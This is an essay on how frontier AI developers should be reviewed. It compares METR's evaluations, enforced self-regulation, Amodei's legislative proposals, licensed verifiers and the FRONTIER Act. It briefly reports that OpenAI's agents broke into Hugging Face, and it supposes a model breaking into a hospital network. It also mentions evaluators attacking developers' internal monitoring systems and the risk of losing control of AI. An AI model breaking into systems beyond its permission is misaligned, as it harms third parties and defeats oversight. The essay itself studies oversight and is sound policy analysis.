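An evaluator may feel this pressure without losing access, because the company also decides what the evaluator may study. In the summer of 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer 2026), a hostile account that draws on METR's own report, the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled. On their first two visits they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen, and they received the full set on the third. They agreed not to examine how the behaviour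 had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had to accept those limits. METR did publish the limits, so readers could see how much the investigation had left out.

Replacing METR with civil servants would not fix this by itself, because a government tester who needs the company's consent is in much the same position as METR. President Trump's executive order on frontier models, for example, created only a voluntary framework for evaluation and early access, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

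### What METR's own disclosures confirm

Gyges also makes factual charges against METR, and METR's published statements settle some of them.

METR acknowledges, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but the person with the conflict may still have written it, so by the accountants' standard METR has not answered the charge.

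METR has a better answer on money. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which Gyges counts as payment worth millions of dollars. The tokens are valuable (Ottenheimer puts the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation at roughly $400,000), but METR cannot pay salaries with them unless it resells them, which Gyges is sure it would never do. They matter more as access, because METR needs them for its tests and a company could stop supplying them.

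Gyges also links METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre from which METR split in 2023. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but says that its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

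METR's public list of supporters doesn't include RAND or Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". It does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR is therefore connected to Anthropic's investors whether or not Gyges's theory about RAND is right. Other supporters on the list include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, according to its *Updates*, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If that total includes the RAND money, RAND's share is about a seventh. METR could survive losing a donor that small, but many of its staff and supporters would still belong to what Karpf calls "a very small world".

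METR is as small as Gyges says, and the comparison with Anthropic's thousands of employees is fair. METR has 35 staff, and its founder, Beth Barnes, says it can raise the money to grow but can't find enough qualified people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* article. Gyges guesses that only a "tiny fraction" of the staff work directly on evaluations, and jokes that there may be too few for a poker game. That looks exaggerated, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff, though some of them do other research.

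Karpf's objection about pay is weaker. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects evaluators on a fifth of an insider's pay to end up applying for jobs at the company. Karpf argues that paying evaluators similar salaries would require money from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. But METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement offers $286,000 to $503,000. METR's donors are also more varied than Karpf supposes. An evaluator may still be tempted to move, because base salary leaves out company shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer.

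### Not a regulator, but not useless

Gyges's broadest charge is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has never claimed otherwise, and in 2024 it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a "malicious lie" and METR complicit for not correcting it. The charge of complicity is hard to sustain because METR had already disclaimed the role, though it could have repeated the disclaimer when Amodei made the comparison.

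METR's work can still be useful. During 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, and they did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from another research group. Finding a weakness takes skill and access. A reviewer needs legal power only when the company refuses to give that access or to fix what the reviewer finds. Gyges is right that a few dozen people can't record everything that happens at Anthropic, but they can learn things about it that no official knows.

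Karpf predicts that arrangements like METR's will end like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Enron is an awkward example for this argument because American securities law already required an outside audit of its accounts. Andersen missed or tolerated the fraud anyway, while earning large fees from Enron. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. Enron is therefore a good argument for using reviewers whom the company does not pay, a condition METR partly meets.

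### Who may accept a risk for everyone else

Karpf would object to a private company choosing its own reviewer and designing the reviewer's rules even if METR were perfectly independent and ten times larger. Gyges similarly argues from history that societies mostly let industries regulate themselves where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. Amodei claims that his industry's products endanger human survival, which none of those industries claims about its own.

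Gyges's account of the history has exceptions. American stockbrokers police one another through a private body, and so do the operators of nuclear plants. But in both cases a federal agency with legal powers oversees the private body, so these exceptions support Gyges's conclusion better than the account itself does.

Democratic standing matters when a reviewer decides how much risk is acceptable, but hardly at all when it tests what a model can do. Nobody needs a public mandate to discover that a model can break into a hospital's network. Releasing that model anyway, because the benefits seem worth the danger, requires one because the people in the hospital have no vote at the company. At present the developer largely makes that decision itself, even under the EU Code. A private evaluator would have no better claim to make it.

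### Khan and the laws that already exist

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wants the government to start with the powers it has. In September 2026 she wrote an op-ed titled, in part, "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants", which she discussed in an NPR interview, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that one of her examples is a 1934 Supreme Court decision that outlawed the kind of "race to the bottom" that people now fear in AI.

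In *FTC v. Keppel*, decided that year, the court upheld an order against a company that sold sweets to children as a kind of lottery, with a penny hidden in a few of the pieces. Rival makers had to copy a practice they thought wrong or lose business. An AI developer that cuts its safety testing to launch sooner puts the same pressure on its competitors. But the decision let the agency ban one established practice after investigating it. It gives officials no right to watch a model in training, and developers don't need their permission to release one, so existing law is better suited to punishing bad practices than to catching dangerous designs.

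On television in October 2026, Khan called for Congress to pass new laws, as it had for railways, medicines and nuclear power (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She also dismissed the White House Accord, saying that social media companies had claimed a decade earlier that existing rules didn't fit their technology and had promised to police themselves. She blames "innumerable harms" on what followed.

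In the same interview, Khan said that people should take the FTC's new investigation with a "huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair has said that President Trump alone decides what it does. This is a serious difficulty for her side, because Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. An outside authority under that kind of control may be no more willing to act than a company's own board. A new agency would need protection from the president, which American courts have become less willing to allow.

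Khan's social media example also doesn't show whether self-policing delayed the law or only filled the gap while legislators disagreed. In AI, the evidence for delay is mixed. New York's lawmakers dropped a requirement for third-party audits before the governor signed the RAISE Act, but Illinois passed an audit law in July 2026, according to Irwin's *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (2026). The Illinois auditors will check whether companies keep their own promises, an approach close to California's. Self-review seems to affect the content of the law more clearly than its timing. Karpf objects to this influence too, because a rule that copies Anthropic's existing practice costs Anthropic little and its rivals more.

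### What a statute would contain

People who hold this view would replace the invitation with a legal right of entry. Inspectors could read training plans and logs, test unfinished models and interview staff, and it would be illegal for the developer to refuse or mislead them. The inspectors would be paid with public money and report to the agency, which could halt a training run or a release and impose fines large enough to change a rich company's behaviour. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million maximum fine is 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion.

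The EU AI Office already has several of these powers, but it has no inspectors stationed inside developers. Adding inspectors would help its officials know when to use those powers.

### Finding the inspectors

Many supporters of private auditing doubt that governments could do this work. Irwin reports that they expect bureaucracy to make officials too slow and politics to interfere with staffing and budgets. They often point to the Food and Drug Administration, which critics accuse of approving medicines too slowly.

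Pay is an obvious problem for public inspectors. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests frontier models, has advertised its most senior research posts at up to about £145,000. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work inside a federal standards agency, and most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000. METR's lowest advertised technical salary is higher than either figure. If low pay turns evaluators into job applicants, as Karpf argues, the danger is greater for public inspectors than for METR.

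Neither of these institutes is a regulator, and they test models largely with the companies' cooperation. The EU AI Office has the legal power but less of the expertise. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce safety standards and that nonprofits are filling the gap. Founders Pledge was raising money for those nonprofits, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, but the chairs who drafted the EU Code made much the same complaint. The office also pays METR, which Gyges considers too small and too close to Anthropic, for technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems.

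Supporters of public authority reply that private auditors would face the same shortage. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one", and private auditors would recruit from it too. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough private bodies exist, although private auditors are usually assumed to be readier. Khan told Krugman, in *lina khan on ai and more*, that governments have at times relied too heavily on consultants, citing New York City's decision to pay McKinsey millions of dollars for advice that amounted to putting rubbish in bins. Legislators could also exempt inspectors from civil service pay scales, charge developers for inspections, and bar inspectors from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave.

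All of that would take years, but some powers need few specialists. An official doesn't have to understand how a model works to demand the log of an incident, compare it with what the company told the public, and fine the company if the two don't match. Judging whether a half-trained model is safe enough to keep training is much harder, and an agency that received that power before it had the staff would probably end up asking the developer whether the model was safe.

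## The case for requiring both at once

An agency that has to ask a developer whether its model is safe can still prosecute anyone who gives it a false answer. John Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) proposes a scheme based on that power. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies and concluded that companies could often inspect themselves better than governments could, but were not always willing to.

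One of his examples was a drug factory in Australia. Its American parent sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, usually for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew in advance. Company inspectors could also use methods that the law denied to officials. One manager suspected that laboratory staff would dismiss any bad result as a testing error, and slipped under-strength samples into their work to see whether they reported them.

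However, managers could overrule the company's inspectors. Braithwaite expected managers to take advice that saved money or cost nothing, and to ignore much of the rest.

### A duty to report being overruled

Under enforced self-regulation, the company and the government would divide the work as follows:

1. The law compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after inviting comments from citizens' groups and other interested parties. It may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature.
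3. The company pays for an independent compliance group, which checks that staff follow the rules and recommends discipline for those who don't.
4. If managers refuse to correct a violation or to act on the group's advice, the head of the group must report the refusal to the regulator. Failing to report it is a crime.
5. The regulator audits the compliance group, carries out occasional inspections of its own, and prosecutes companies that break their rules.

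The duty to report connects internal safety review to outside regulation. Suppose a frontier developer's head of safety review rejects a training plan because the test machines can reach the internet, and the chief executive goes ahead anyway. The head of safety review would have to tell the regulator or risk prosecution. The regulator would hear about the danger from someone who understood it, possibly before the training run finished.

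The compliance group's routine reports would stay private. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug laboratories to set up quality assurance units in 1978, companies objected that staff would write less frankly if they knew officials would read their reports. The agency agreed not to ask for the reports in routine inspections. Braithwaite's compromise was to let a company keep its compliance group's reports private as long as it followed the group's advice.

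California and the EU already require the first of these steps, but neither requires an official to approve a framework before the developer relies on it. California protects risk staff who go to the authorities but doesn't require them to go, whereas Braithwaite would legally require one named person to report.

Braithwaite expected most managers to back down before anyone had to report them. Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year in profit from the chemical Kepone, then paid almost $30 million in fines, settlements and other costs after polluting the James River with it. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. A compliance officer who threatened to report the pollution would have had a strong argument for stopping it.

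No industry had adopted the whole scheme, so the case for it was partly a prediction. The nearest examples came from aviation and mining. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules written by their own company.

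### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a similar combination for AI. Anthropic had mostly pushed for transparency laws until then, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. He also wanted unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

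In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. First, embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, those countries' governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

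Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, saw a gap in the first step. Bank examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business or replace its managers, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, put the evaluators and the power to block models into one outline for legislation. It has five elements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the wording, which assigns duties to developers and to outsiders:

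| Element | What developers would do | What outsiders would do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally; disclose serious incidents | Read the disclosures |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models for mandatory tests | Government agencies, or bodies they license, run the tests; the government can block a release, a training run or internal use |
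| Embedded evaluators | Give them roughly the access of an employee | Judge whether safety practices are adequate and work as described |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models | A qualified agency can lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Improve safety and security as capabilities grow | The government blocks models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

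In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that developers use for research into new capabilities. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would rather limit computing power, but he supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators.

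Amodei's outline describes outside checks in more detail than the company's own. A developer could carry out every risk assessment and still let its chief executive overrule the people who wrote them. Legislators could fill that gap by adding Braithwaite's duty to report.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how far a federal law should override state law. Amodei wants a federal act mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal statute that overrides state rules, because a patchwork would be costly and confusing. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according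 to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would let a federal law override state rules only on the specific functions it takes over, and only if the federal law is strong.

For anyone who wants several layers of review, a state law is worth keeping if officials learn something from it that they would not learn otherwise. California's summaries of the risks from internal use may meet that standard. If five states each collect the same incident report, developers have five times the paperwork and officials learn nothing extra.

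### How much a second reviewer adds

The same test applies to inside and outside reviewers. Suppose a developer's models contain 100 serious faults over several years. The developer's own reviewers miss 20 of them, and outside reviewers miss 30.

If the two groups' misses are independent, the outsiders miss 30 per cent of the 20 faults the insiders missed, which is 6. Adding the outsiders therefore cuts the number of missed faults from 20 to 6, even though they are worse at finding faults than the insiders.

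Now suppose the groups tend to miss the same faults. Correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if one group's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. For miss rates *a* and *b* and correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both groups miss a fault is 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.15. The outsiders are as skilled as before and still miss 30 faults in all, but about 15 of these are among the 20 that the insiders missed, so the outsiders catch only about 5 of those 20 instead of 14.

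Outside review can also change how hard the insiders work. If they relax because someone else is checking, and now miss 40 faults, 12 get past both groups even when their misses are independent.

| Faults missed out of 100 | By insiders | By outsiders | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders working alone | 20 | – | 20 |
| Independent misses | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Insiders relax, independent misses | 40 | 30 | 12 |
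| Insiders relax, correlation of 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 23 |

In the last row, the two reviews together miss more faults than the insiders did alone. At that correlation, the outside review brings no gain if the insiders go from missing 20 faults to missing about 31. The argument for two layers therefore depends on outsiders having their own information and on insiders working as hard as before.

It also depends on someone acting on what the reviewers find. When misses are independent and nobody relaxes, the insiders catch 24 faults, out of 100, that the outsiders miss. If managers ignore half of those warnings, 12 more faults stay in the models, and the total rises from 6 to 18. Braithwaite designed the duty to report for these cases.

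The real rates are hard to measure because a fault that both groups miss goes uncounted until it causes trouble. A regulator could roughly estimate the rates by planting known faults, as the drug company's manager did, and recording who finds them.

### Giving outsiders information of their own

Outsiders who work from a file the company prepared will tend to miss whatever the company left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a way to grade how much auditors depend on the company for information. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's systems, practices, and safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

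Brundage and colleagues' scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the whole organisation. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

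At higher levels of the scale, the two groups should be less likely to miss the same faults. An AAL-1 audit is probably closer to the row in the invented example with 15 missed faults than to the row with 6. The leading developers also have the most to hide from competitors, so the higher levels are hardest to reach at the companies where they would be most useful.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers. Audit findings would state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and staff moving between auditors and developers in either direction would observe a cooling-off period. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the public board that Congress created after Enron, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several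 contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more audits, but they also have experience of what companies withhold.

A narrower kind of outside check needs less expertise. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers having an independent party assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. The paper compares options, from "minimalist" to "comprehensive", for who should do the review, what they should see and how the results should affect development. Such reviews could make companies keep their promises more often, but would bring some expense, embarrassment and risk of leaked secrets.

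A company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review. Under enforced self-regulation, the regulator would already have judged the framework, so passing the review would mean more. The two proposals work well together, provided the regulator can recognise a weak framework.

Independent safety information is of little use without an authority to receive it. Braithwaite describes how two competitors of the drug company Richardson-Merrell ran their own tests on its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. Their knowledge didn't depend on what the company disclosed, but they warned only the company, which ignored them. Braithwaite thought an industry body that collected such test results might have averted the disaster that followed.

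### Keeping insiders at work

Braithwaite's interviews also suggest that insiders relax when they expect an official to check. A senior executive at an international drug company in Australia said that if the company fudged a research result, it was up to the health department to find out: "It's not our responsibility. That's their job." An American executive said that colleagues who disagreed about a drug's safety sometimes left the decision to the FDA. These remarks don't show how common the attitude was, but both executives worked in an industry with a powerful regulator of the kind many people want for AI.

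Braithwaite expected companies to care more about rules they had written themselves. That may be true of the people who wrote the rules, but an engineer who joins two years later will probably see little difference between the company's rulebook and the government's.

Liability is a more direct remedy. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Companies would still be responsible for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. If passing an outside test gave a developer immunity, its staff would have less reason to keep looking for faults that the test didn't cover.

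Amodei also thinks liability isn't enough by itself. Mowshowitz criticises other parts of the essay but agrees on both points. Courts usually act after the harm is done, and a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Regulators can discourage insiders by how they treat honest companies. In 1979 SmithKline discovered contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, praised the employee who had found them and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Braithwaite that an FDA press release then gave the impression that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall. They said they were "terribly discouraged". Braithwaite wanted regulators to inspect companies less if their internal systems had proved effective, so that companies would gain from finding their own faults.

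Outside authority can also strengthen the inside review. A compliance officer whose report could bring in the regulator has more influence over managers and may get staff and data more easily. If that improvement halved the insiders' misses in the invented example, from 20 to 10, two independent reviews would together miss 3.

### Who is responsible for a missed fault

Critics of layered review can still object that it makes it unclear who is responsible. After an accident, the developer can say the evaluator raised no concerns, the evaluator can say the developer withheld the relevant logs, and the agency can blame both.

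Part of the answer is to make a named person responsible for each decision. At some American drug companies that Braithwaite studied, the head of quality control signed a written decision on every batch. Only the company's president could overrule it, also in writing. Few presidents would risk their careers for one batch of a drug. An AI company's chief executive might take that risk for a model worth billions of dollars, but it would at least be clear afterwards who had decided.

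Braithwaite also found that drug companies kept some records to establish who was at fault and others to hide it from outsiders. Companies often blurred responsibility deliberately. He suggested requiring compliance directors to sign a quarterly declaration that, for every violation they found, either the company had corrected it or they had reported it. An AI law could similarly make the developer answerable for the model and the evaluator answerable for the accuracy of the evaluation.

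Once an agency can block a model, people will reasonably take its silence as approval, even if it lacked the time and knowledge to judge. Lifland accepts that decisions to block models will involve contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He would still rather give the government that power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

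### Whether the rules favour Anthropic

Karpf's objection that Anthropic gains from rules based on its own practice applies here too. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on model testing alongside Amodei's June essay, and it already hosts embedded evaluators, while its rivals would have to recruit and accommodate them. Hill points out that continuous supervision is expensive and can strengthen large firms that can afford it. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is attractive to the company in the lead.

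The November proposals would restrict Anthropic more than its current practice does. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors, but Anthropic has committed to only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland's modelling suggests that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, compared with about two weeks for the shorter one, though these forecasts are very uncertain.

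That gap is also an argument for legislation. Amodei runs the company and thinks 60 days is the prudent minimum, but he has still chosen 14. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, whereas a law would make them wait too.

Legislators could reduce Anthropic's advantage by exempting smaller companies, as California does from its heavier duties, or by letting each developer meet a common minimum standard in its own way. Under enforced self-regulation, a rival could use its own methods if it persuaded the regulator that they were as safe as Anthropic's. But Braithwaite admitted that there was no satisfactory answer to companies that slipped evasive wording into their rules, because their lawyers would spend longer on the text than any government employee. An agency that let a dozen developers write different rules would have to check all of them for such wording.

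## The case for licensed private reviewers or insurers

Some supporters of outside review think a government agency is the wrong body to do it, because agencies struggle to recruit people who can judge a developer's safety plan. They agree with an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that the public has no independent way to tell developers with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. But they want the government to license private companies to do the checking, or to make developers buy insurance and leave the checking to the insurers.

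### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the first version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), starts from two problems. Legislators can't turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies. But most of the engineers on those bodies work for companies that will use the standards, and some of the details are political questions. When a private institute wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, people agreed that boilers shouldn't explode, but they disagree today about how much risk to accept from a useful AI system.

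Hadfield and Clark propose that the government answer the political questions and private companies answer the technical ones. They call these companies private regulators, while American legislators call them independent verification organisations, or verifiers for short.

The proposal's main example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government first sets the outcome it wants, high confidence that a model won't make it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce dangerous toxins, without specifying how to test for it. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed verifier. Companies that want to be licensed as verifiers submit their methods to an expert panel, which approves the methods it expects to achieve the outcome.

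Each developer then chooses a verifier, pays it and has to meet its requirements. The verifier might attack the model to see what it will reveal, monitor the developer's systems automatically, or impose fines with the government's authorisation. The developer can switch to a rival that does the job more cheaply. The government audits the verifiers, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

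Licensed private reviewers are outside firms whose business is writing and enforcing rules for developers, whereas under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation each company writes its own. Hadfield and Clark hope this market will draw investors and engineers into building better tools for checking AI, which they don't expect governments to invent. A reviewer could also hold licences from several countries with different targets, so a developer might satisfy them all through one firm.

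The scheme works best when officials can count how often the harm occurs. Self-driving cars crash often enough for an agency to compare the crash records of different verifiers' customers. Even a bad verifier could go years without a biological weapons attack, so there the panel has to judge verifiers' methods instead. Governments would need technical expertise for this, as Hadfield and Clark accept, but less than an agency that examined every model itself.

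Hadfield and Clark say that verifiers would compete on cost and not on quality, because every licensed verifier must achieve the required outcome. A verifier that does much better than required gets no reward for it. If officials measure the outcome badly, the cheapest verifier that passes may not be very good.

### Certification in return for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, proposes an optional system. The government would authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have wrongfully harmed) when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model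 to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer.

The certifying body would examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Ball argues that this makes more sense than certifying one model, because developers now change their models almost weekly. A private body could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

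Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight, while Ball would let them choose whether the legal protection it brings is worth the trouble of earning it. Under Ball's scheme, a developer that doesn't expect to lose many lawsuits has little reason to join, and one with poor safety practices may not qualify. Nobody would have to review the second developer, even though it is the one the public would most want reviewed. The protection also removes some of the pressure from lawsuits, which Amodei wants to keep alongside any testing regime. It covers only misuse by customers, though, so a developer would presumably still be liable if its model broke into a hospital's network without anyone asking it to.

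### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act. It was still with two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

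The bill's heaviest duties fall on developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to retain a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Developers with at least $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework.

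Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine internal use as well as releases. At least every six months, they would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. Violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

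A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. Ignoring the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Outside an emergency, the verifier has less power. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill sets no specific penalty for failing to carry them out. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and these might fill the gap.

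The bill's safety standard is also vague. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite verdicts because one expected greater medical benefits from the model. Unless the under secretary's rules are much more precise, private companies would make the political judgement that Hadfield and Clark wanted to reserve for governments.

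King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this flexibility to detailed technical standards fixed in law. Industry critics had already objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the bill's predecessor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. State attorneys general could still request the federal reports and sue over violations.

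### What the states have passed

Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot that will run from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five verifiers. A certified company sued over an injury or property damage can offer its certificate as evidence, provided the verifier checked for that kind of harm. It can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also can't use it if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

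Fathom says the state sets the safety goals. Under the act, however, each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk when it applies, and the department decides whether to approve the application.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes it as a state framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and their safeguards. One version of the bill followed Ball more closely. That version shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI.

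Virginia has gone less far. Its bill began as a plan for state licences, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), but the law the governor signed in April 2026 only requires a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026.

### Hiring one's own referee

LawAI's essay objects that in most of these schemes the developer chooses and pays its verifier. A verifier that fails a developer may lose that customer, and other developers will notice. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. But a verifier that owns no shares in developers and has hired none of their former employees still needs clients, and nothing in the bill itself stops a developer from replacing a verifier it finds too strict.

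The small number of clients makes this worse. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income from these assessments if one left.

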